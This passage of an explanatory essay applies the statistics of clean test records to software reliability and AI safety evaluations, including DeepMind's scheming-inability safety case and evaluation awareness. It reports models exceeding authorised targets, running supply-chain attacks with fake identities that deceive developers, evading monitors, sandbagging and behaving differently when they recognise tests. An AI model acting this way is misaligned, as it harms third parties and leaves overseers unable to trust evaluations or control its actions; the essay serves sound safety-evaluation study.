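Evidence about the design can therefore support conclusions that a feasible amount of testing cannot. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this to new aircraft. A thousand test flights cannot support a prediction about the tens of millions of flights a successful type will make, but they may support one about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a prediction about the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

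This reasoning is only as good as the value of q. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an assessor starts out knowing nothing about a development method, and it has succeeded on all n earlier projects, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore justify 90% confidence, provided the new project resembles the old ones. In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Without such data, a high value of q is hard to defend.

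A single failure also rules out the possibility that the program has no faults. In the simplest case, the assessor has said nothing else about the failure rate, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. To avoid this, the assessor has to make further claims about how likely various failure rates are.

Conservative inference can also require more testing. Suppose an assessor wants 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If all failure rates are equally likely, 4,602 clean demands are enough. Salako and Muhammad then kept only that prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 clean demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from details of the original prior that an assessor would struggle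 to justify.

The method has not made test-driving a practical way to show that driverless cars are safe either. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) used several priors to calculate how many miles it would take to show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, and the distance was prohibitively long with every prior.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines whether an old safety record can reduce the testing needed in new conditions. In its example, a car that has driven in a city in winter must now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car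 fails in at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this minimum to 89.9%.

The winter record is still useful, providing as much evidence as about 120 summer scenarios, but each winter scenario counts for only about an eighth of a summer one. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the assessor's 10% doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

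### The floor set by a blind spot

All these calculations assume that a test would detect the hazard if it were present. No number of clean tests for *Salmonella* would have shown that infant formula was free of the toxin cereulide. A blind spot is a way for the hazard to be present that none of the tests can detect, however often testers repeat them.

Suppose that a fraction b of hazards fall in the blind spot, and that each test detects any other hazard with probability s. Assume also that the tests err independently and never give false alarms. If the hazard is present, the probability of n clean tests is

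b + (1 − b)(1 − s)ⁿ

If the hazard is absent, all the tests are certain to be clean, so this is also the likelihood ratio of the clean run. As n grows, the second term shrinks to zero and the first stays the same. Clean tests can therefore never multiply the odds of the hazard by less than b. (The floor is the same if there are false alarms, as long as a hidden hazard and a safe product produce them equally often.)

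The table uses a prior of 20%, a sensitivity of 0.3 and a blind spot that contains a tenth of hazards.

| Clean tests | Probability of the hazard, no blind spot | Probability of the hazard, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2.4% |

After one clean test, the blind spot hardly affects the probability of the hazard, but after 20 that probability is more than 100 times what it would be without the blind spot. Another 80 clean tests barely change it. If the decision threshold is 1%, no number of these tests will justify using the product.

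A different kind of test would help much more. Suppose a new method detects half of the hazards in the blind spot. After the first 20 tests, one clean result from the new method would reduce the probability from 2.5% to about 1.2%, a larger reduction than another century of testing with the old method could produce. This is a good reason to pay for a second method once the first has a reasonably long clean record.

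The size of a blind spot is usually unknown. Testers can try to measure it with positive controls, which are cases known to contain the hazard, but the rule of three applies to these too. If repeated testing detects the hazard in all 30 controls, the blind spot could still contain up to about 10% of hazards, and it would take 300 controls to reduce that limit to 1%. The controls must also resemble the hazards testers are worried about. People generally make controls from hazards they already understand, so the controls may be the cases least likely to fall in a blind spot.

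Uncertainty about b does not remove the floor. An assessor who thinks the blind spot is equally likely to contain none of the hazards or 20% of them should use the average, 10%, which gives the same column of figures.

Littlewood and Strigini noticed a related change between their two papers. In 1993, the main limit on statistical testing was time. By 2011, computers had become cheap enough to simulate a huge number of tests, so doubts about the testing equipment mattered more. For example, testers rely on another program to check whether each output is right. If that program accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, a billion clean tests provide no evidence that the software never gives it.

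### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three also requires independent trials, tests that resemble real use, a system that stays the same and a full report of the results. Small departures from these conditions can make a clean record much less informative.

A laboratory that takes ten samples from each of 30 batches has done 300 tests. If the toxin is either in all of a batch or in none of it, those tests count as only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the share of contaminated batches is 10% rather than 1%. Software testers make the same mistake when they count many nearly identical inputs as independent tests.

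When trials may be related, a longer clean run can reduce confidence in a system. Suppose the system either fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on each run, or fails in 1% of conditions, with every test taking place under the same conditions so that all succeed or all fail. A clean run of 10,000 tests has a probability of 37% in the first case and 99% in the second, so it multiplies the odds of the second, less reliable system by 2.7. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, under conservative inference, successful runs can eventually lower the assessor's guaranteed confidence when the other evidence of reliability is weak. Testers can avoid this by varying the conditions, which makes related trials a less plausible explanation for a clean record.

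Tests may also be easier than real use. Suppose a car drives 300 test routes in good weather without failing. If 5% of real journeys involve snow, and the car fails on half of those, its true failure rate is at least 2.5%, even though the rule of three gave a limit of 1%. That limit was correct for journeys like the ones in the test. A system that behaves differently when it recognises a test, as some AI models may, creates the same problem even if the test looks realistic to people.

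A clean record also applies only to the version that produced it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a message to an engineers' mailing list, Strigini defends the argument for hundreds of millions of test miles but points out that it assumes the car and its pattern of use don't change. Developers are unlikely to leave a car's software unchanged for the 12 years that a fleet of 100 would need to drive that far. If they update it every month, they must either discard the old miles or explain why the new version is no worse.

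A repair may fail to remove a fault or may introduce a new one. Some testers fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed that it is more cautious to keep the full record and assume that the fix did nothing. In the example with 46 future demands and all failure rates equally likely, one failure raises the total number of demands needed from 4,602 to 9,229. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, testers who kept the record would need 8,229 more demands, rather than the 4,602 needed after starting again.

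Restarting the count after each failure is especially misleading if nobody reports the failures. A company whose product fails once in 100 uses would need about 1,940 trials on average to get 300 clean ones in a row. It could then publish those 300 as evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The full record would show about 19 failures and give a good estimate of the true rate.

A record can also include every failure and still leave out too much detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car needs to intervene. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that gives only the total of four failures would not show how many were missed dangers. They find that even assessors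 who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Making absence the claim to prove

A conventional significance test starts from the hypothesis that there is no effect, so a small study favours the product. Butler and Finelli describe standard reliability testing similarly, as starting from the hypothesis that the system is reliable enough and looking for evidence against it.

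Suppose a product may fail at most 1% of the time, and an inspector runs 50 trials. At the usual 5% significance level, the inspector rejects the product only after three or more failures. A product that fails 5% of the time would pass 54% of these inspections.

In equivalence testing, the tester first chooses a margin, the largest effect small enough to accept. The starting hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large, instead of that there is no effect, and the tester has to find evidence against it. If the margin is a 1% failure rate, no product can pass after only 50 trials, because a product that fails 1% of the time would have a clean run of 50 about 60% of the time. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 clean trials to pass.

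The same method can compare two groups. In the earlier trial, 10% of untreated patients develop a complication. Suppose doctors would accept a drug that raised this rate by less than 5 percentage points. If 10 of the 100 patients in each group develop the complication, a conventional test finds no difference. But the 95% upper limit on the increase is about 7 points, so the trial has not shown that the drug is acceptable. If the drug has no effect on the rate, the trial would need about 450 patients in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below 5 points.

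Strictly, equivalence means the effect is neither much higher nor much lower than zero. Researchers usually test each side at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. When only harm matters, they need to test only that side, using what is called a non-inferiority test.

Reversing the hypotheses protects the public from weak studies, but it can keep good products off the market. If the standard is 300 trials without a failure, a product that fails only once in 1,000 uses will be rejected 26% of the time. A larger test can reduce this problem without relaxing the standard. With 630 trials and up to two failures allowed, the tester can still claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and the same product would pass about 97% of the time.

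An equivalence test makes the precautionary principle workable, because the seller has to rule out only harms larger than a stated margin, with a stated chance of error. People can still disagree about the margin, since a generous one would let a harmful product count as equivalent to a safe one. They should set it before they see the results and base it on how bad the harm would be. Even then, the test covers only the outcomes measured.

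## How AI developers argue from dangerous abilities that were not observed

Before an AI company releases a model, it has to judge whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company. It cannot find out by letting the model try, so it tests for the abilities that the harm would require. If the model lacks them, the company argues that the model cannot cause the harm, whatever anyone intends.

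In an inability argument, a developer argues that an AI system is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. This is one kind of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. The evidence is mostly that tests did not find the abilities, so its strength depends on how likely the tests were to find them if the model had them.

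### The steps of the argument

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out a standard version. Applied to cyberattacks, it goes as follows.

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, works out how a user or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, that a model would have to be able to do in order to carry out those plans.
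3. The developer trains the model on the tasks, for example with demonstrations by human experts, and it still fails them.
4. Such training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will not gain the ability while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

Only step 3 is a test result. The other steps are reasons to think that the result matters, and they need their own evidence. If the red team overlooks a plan, for instance, the proxy tasks will not test for it, and running them more often will not help.

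Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a safety case in which the developer lists abilities that the model must not have ("red lines") and gives evidence that it has none of them. They do not claim that such a case would be good enough, even for the next few models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides a template for a safety case about cyberattacks.

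### Why failing an easy test is good evidence

A great advantage of an inability argument is that it does not depend on how the model tends to behave or what its users intend. If a model cannot do the harm, it would be safe even if the developer removed every restriction and let anyone download it. It is much harder to show that a model capable of the harm would never do it.

Developers can also design tests so that a model's failure is strong evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. For example, a red team can test a model on an easier task that is only one part of a real attack, rather than on something as hard as the whole attack.

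| | Model with the dangerous ability succeeds | Model without it succeeds | Success multiplies the odds of danger by | Failure divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task as hard as the real attack | 30% | 1% | 30 | 1.4 |
| Easier task | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 12 |

A developer who wants to rely on a model's failures as evidence of safety should choose tasks that are easier than the dangerous task itself. An easier task has high sensitivity, meaning that a model with the dangerous ability is very likely to pass it, so failing it is strong evidence of inability. It is a poor way to prove that a model is dangerous, because many harmless models will also pass.

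The 95% in the table depends on good elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. If the testers use clumsy instructions or give the model the wrong tools, a capable model might fail the easier task 30% of the time instead of 5%. Failure would then divide the odds by only 2. Clymer and colleagues propose training the model on the task to prevent this.

A safety margin allows for progress between tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses one. The company sets an alert threshold below each danger level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the danger level. The margin must be wide enough to cover the fastest improvement likely in that time.

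These features make the argument strong when a model is clearly weak. If the model cannot complete the first stage of an attack after weeks of training and help from experts, there is little reason to worry that it can complete the whole attack. The argument gets harder to make as models improve, because they start to pass the easy tasks. The developer must then either give up the argument or move to harder tasks, where failure is weaker evidence.

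### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's leading models. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what its developers intended. Barrett and colleagues describe the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses.

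The case concerns a model that the company uses internally, for example to write code. It has two parts. The first is that a scheming model would need both of two abilities:

- stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, because the usual oversight of employees has been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company
- basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them

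The second part is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, according to tests of both.

The argument can be much stronger when a harm requires two abilities. If the tests leave a 10% chance that the model has each ability, and the two are independent, the chance that it has both is only 1%. But if the same problem, such as poor elicitation or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), could hide both abilities, the chance could be as high as 10%.

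DeepMind used five tests of stealth. One required the model to do something subversive and remove the traces, another to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor would not detect it, and a third to break rules strategically over a long task. The other two concerned patterns of oversight and attempts to sway a person's decision. DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than humans on these tasks, and the model did poorly on the tests of covering tracks and evading the monitor. The results of the decision test were less reassuring, since the models swayed people without being noticed 35–56% of the time.

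There were also eleven tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it could finish its task only by changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs. Models failed most of these tests.

### What six reviewers made of the results

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case for about one day a week over three months, with a team of six. They asked three questions about each set of tests: whether the tasks measure the ability in question (proxy validity), whether the model really did badly on them (performance), and whether doing badly on them means the model would lack the ability in real use (transfer). For each question, they judged how strongly the evidence supported DeepMind's claim.

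| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | moderate | weak |
| Performance | moderate | moderate |
| Transfer | weak | weak |

They concluded that the evidence moderately supports the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot reliably do these particular tasks. It only weakly supports the claim that the model lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment, which is the claim a company needs when deciding how to use the model.

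The reviewers' best point about proxy validity is that nine of the eleven awareness tests are so similar that the set should count as roughly three distinct tests. Suppose each distinct test would detect the ability half the time in a model that has it, and never gave a false alarm. Failing eleven independent tests would divide the odds that the model has the ability by 2,048, while failing three would divide them by only 8. The tests could also miss awareness because DeepMind's own account of the ability includes seeking new information, but the tests mostly measure whether a model will remove an obstacle on a Linux computer.

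Barrett and colleagues think that only two of the five stealth tests, covering tracks and evading the monitor, give DeepMind's claim much support. A model could fail the long rule-breaking task because it plans badly, even if it is good at hiding. They count the oversight and decision tests as weak evidence against the claim.

Performance was the least disputed question, although DeepMind had acknowledged that the human results it used for comparison were few and noisy. A difference between a model and a handful of people may be partly due to luck.

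The weakest step in the argument was the inference from the test results to how the model would behave in use inside a company. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, but a model in use there may have a memory, internal tools, and software that lets it work through long tasks. The reviewers' diagram of such a system had 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered one. The others could supply part of what the model lacks. For example, stored notes from earlier sessions could give it knowledge of its circumstances that it would not have worked out alone. A series of harmless-looking steps could also escape notice even if the model were not especially stealthy.

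The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires so much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing losses of perhaps $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of bad code. Neither failure involved concealment. The CrowdStrike losses meet the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, though Knight's do not. Because both failures were accidents, they don't show how easily a saboteur could get past the same checks, but they do show that a single bad change can get through, which casts doubt on the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm.

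Some of the criticism depends on the purpose of the safety case. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. They also tried to show that the system was unsafe, as safety engineers recommend, to counter the natural bias of people who write their own safety cases. They gave no numerical likelihood ratios because they thought any figures would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much to combine. Their ratings of "weak" and "moderate" are therefore expert opinions that another team might revise.

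Even a sympathetic reader would distinguish the two claims, because DeepMind itself said that its tests might be too specific, that better tools might later bring out more ability, and that models might act too fast for human oversight. It still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors, within about four months. The reviewers point out that DeepMind did not estimate how much risk these doubts left. The company clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers describe their contact with it as limited and do not report an exchange of arguments.

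### Assuming a danger until tests rule it out

A developer making an inability argument needs a rule for inconclusive test results. Under a rule-in standard, the developer treats a model as dangerous only after tests show that it is, while under a rule-out standard, the developer assumes it is dangerous until tests show otherwise.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has reached a danger level. A negative result on a test with 60% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate lowers that probability to about 15%. A developer who requires positive evidence of danger would put the model in the lower category. One who requires the probability to fall below 5% would keep it in the higher category, and would need a negative result from a test with about 89% sensitivity, instead of 60%, to move it.

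The choice of standard also affects how hard a developer tries to build good tests. Under a rule-in standard, a company that wants a low rating benefits from tests that miss dangerous abilities. A rule-out standard gives the company a reason to build better tests, because a weak test leaves the high rating in place.

OpenAI has increasingly used the rule-out standard. Its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, define danger levels that include High and, above it, Critical. Since July 2025, it has rated some models High as a precaution. In August 2026, while still testing a model named Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential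 critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical, but paused work with it that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to the article, the company had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September. It reported that Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. The company worried that the model had seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Checking for leaked answers was sensible because they can make a model seem to have an ability it lacks. If a model fails even after seeing the answers, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability.

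*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model failed most of the company's medium and hard hacking challenges and solved none in the top category. Yet the model also found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. A developer could list dozens of failed challenges in a safety case, but a few successes of the right kind would still show that the model had the ability.

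OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biological and chemical threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. Reaching High does not show whether a model has reached Critical, so the developer has to interpret a new set of negative findings. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident" that it does not. A strict rule-out standard would require a Critical rating for a model when that level could not be confidently ruled out.

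The rule-out standard has drawbacks. Strict safeguards may stop security staff from using a model to find flaws in their own systems, and developers should count this loss when they set the decision threshold. Also, if a company rates nearly every new model High because it cannot rule the level out, outsiders can hardly tell from the rating which models have the ability. It helps if the company states, as OpenAI did in August, whether it found the ability or only failed to rule it out.

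Models can also exceed the expectations of the people who design the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. In December AISI announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

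The test was easier than AISI intended because, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into outer ones. No security team was watching, and the testers had switched off one of Windows' protections. These problems weaken the conclusion that Astra could break into a real company. If Sol had the same head start, its failure is stronger evidence that it could not break into one. But that evidence applied only to Sol, and a developer who had relied on it to judge the next model would have been wrong.

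### How often a short test finds nothing

A model may have an ability, or a dangerous habit, and show it only some of the time. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets that its instructions had not authorised. These were supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. The model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never completed one.

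If the runs are independent, the chance that ten runs of Sol show no attack is 0.937¹⁰, or 52%.

| Runs | Chance of seeing no attack by Sol | Chance of seeing no attack by Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 71% |
| 5 | 72% | 18% |
| 10 | 52% | 3% |
| 20 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 4% | practically 0 |

A tester would need 47 runs of Sol but only nine of Astra to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. The negative result for GPT-5.5 should be read with the same caution because AISI used a smaller set of tests for that model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. If AISI had done only ten runs, an attack rate of up to about 26% would still have been plausible by the method behind the rule of three.

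AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks. Some attacks also followed an automatic reply that told Astra to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as permission. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed parts of the environment, but Astra still occasionally attacked other targets. AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

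In an earlier incident, such behaviour was spread unevenly across models. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the ten runs and Sol for the others. The clean records of the other five models are only mildly reassuring. If AISI divided the runs about equally, each model had roughly 17, and a model that misbehaved 6.3% of the time would get through 17 runs without an incident about a third of the time.

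These figures describe what models tend to do, but tests of ability have the same problem. If a model can complete an attack in one attempt out of 100, ten test runs will all fail 90% of the time. An attacker who can make 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers who base a safety case on ten failures would have to explain why attackers could not keep trying.

Rates also depend on the situation. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office and browsing tasks, the opposite of AISI's ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes forecasting misbehaviour by simulating how staff use the company's coding tool. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that automatic checks in that simulation flagged 34 serious cases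 in 54,218 Astra tasks, against 73 cases for Sol. Astra's rate was about one task in 1,600, several hundred times lower than in AISI's attack scenario.

Both results can be correct. Most office work gives a model no reason to attack anyone, while AISI built its scenario to resemble earlier incidents. The low rate helps predict behavior in ordinary use, but applying it to security work would be a mistake. Even in ordinary use, a million real tasks at Astra's rate would produce about 630 serious cases, though a test of 1,000 simulated tasks would show none more than half the time.

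Many published tests do not include enough information for these calculations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

### Forecasting behaviour that no test has shown

Developers cannot run a billion tests before release, but they can learn more from each one. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, propose a way to do so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

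A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions another. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries that both led to refusals look identical in an ordinary test record, even if one has an elicitation probability of one in 100, which is high enough to be a warning, and the other has a probability of only one in a billion.

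The method measures this probability for each query in a small test, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. It then looks at the ten highest values and how they rise as the number of queries grows. Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, which is roughly the worst to expect among n queries. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, under fairly general conditions,

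−log Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten highest values. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies −log Q by the same fraction.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in queries. This gives a probability of 10 to the power of −2.67, or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst of a million. The tester can make this forecast without ever having seen a harmful answer.

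Low probabilities can also add up over many queries. If a model has one chance in 10,000 of producing instructions for a weapon on each of 100,000 queries, it will almost certainly do so at least once.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the formula to between 100 and 1,000 queries and predicted the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer too confident.

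The main experiments measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, such as a recipe for chlorine gas. This takes little compute but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that suggested harmful content. Its predictions of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. The team also had some success predicting which instructions would make a model choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though a model may act differently when it is not choosing from a list.

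A tenfold error is large in most engineering, but a forecast with that error is still more informative than an ordinary test that finds nothing, which cannot distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. A more serious limitation is that the forecasts assume queries after release will resemble those in the test. Attackers change their methods in response to a model's refusals, and users find new uses for the model. The largest forecasts also covered only about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while popular models handle billions a day. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts can be extended further, but they lacked the resources to check.

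Later work has tried to measure rare behaviour more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce harmful answers only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method steers the model to make such answers more common and combines this with standard techniques for estimating rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual events and warns that finding a failure does not show how often it happens. A red team may search hard enough to find a failure that no ordinary user would meet, or miss a common one because it searched in the wrong place.

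*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulations of ordinary use become less precise as events get rarer. The paper proposes a method for models whose inner workings the tester cannot see, and uses it to estimate how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources.

Developers also want to see what a rare failure looks like before it happens, so that they can prevent it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of a chosen behaviour without waiting for it to occur by chance. It uses behaviours that a computer can recognise from simple patterns in the text, such as swearing or switching languages. Even for these simple behaviours, no method produced examples that both took little compute to find and were representative of how the model would really fail.

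## When the system under test can recognise the test

Testing a batch of formula for a toxin does not change the toxin, but a language model may act differently if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The model may behave well in the test and badly elsewhere, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately failing a task it could do.

Recognition can create a blind spot like the one in the section on runs of clean tests. Suppose a test catches 90% of the hazardous models that don't adapt to it, none of those that do, and never raises a false alarm. If a is the share of hazardous models that recognise the test and adapt, a clean result multiplies the odds of hazard by

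a + (1 − a) × 0.1

The table starts from a 20% probability that the model is hazardous.

| Hazardous models that recognise the test and adapt | A clean result multiplies the odds by | Probability of hazard after one clean test | After many clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2.4% | practically 0 |
| Half | 0.55 | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Nine in ten | 0.91 | 18.5% | 18.4% |

The test is almost useless in the bottom row, but a developer would measure its sensitivity as 90% if they used models too weak to recognise it.

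Recognition matters here only if it makes a hazardous model look safer, since a harmless model would pass anyway. If 95% of hazardous models recognise the test but only one in ten of those changes its behaviour, a is 9.5%, and a clean result still multiplies the odds of a hazard by about 0.19. To judge a clean result, we therefore need to know both how often models recognise tests and how recognition changes their behaviour.

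### How often models recognise tests

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at OpenAI with GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model classified 98.9–100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations were understandably mistaken for tests, because the users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

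A model that used this ability to decide when to misbehave would pass almost every traditional test and still misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. But the researchers asked a separate copy of the model, which saw the whole record, and the copy that did the task may never have assessed whether it was in a test.

Evaluators therefore also search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for remarks about being tested. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reportedly saw the rate of such remarks rise from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. OpenAI reports that when Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Anthropic says that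 its Sonnet 5 makes such remarks significantly more often than its earlier models.

A model may mention less often that it could be in a test even as it gets better at recognising tests, so a fall in unprompted mentions is not necessarily good news. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by AISI of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When AISI asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

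Suppose that whenever a model mentioned the test, it also recognised it when asked. Then Opus 4.5 mentioned 88% of the tests it recognised (11.0 ÷ 12.5), and Opus 4.6 only 5%. Silence from Opus 4.5 therefore divided the odds that it had recognised the test by about 8, while silence from Opus 4.6 reduced them by only 5%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a lack of such remarks is not itself evidence that a model is unaware. This repeats the motto about absent evidence, which is wrong for Opus 4.5 and nearly right for Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, expects later versions of Opus to recognise more tests but mention them less, partly because it will be too obvious to them that they are being tested to need reasoning.

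The 45.5% may be too high, though. Donnelly and colleagues point out that asking a model whether it was in a test does not reveal whether it realised this during the task.

### Looking inside the model

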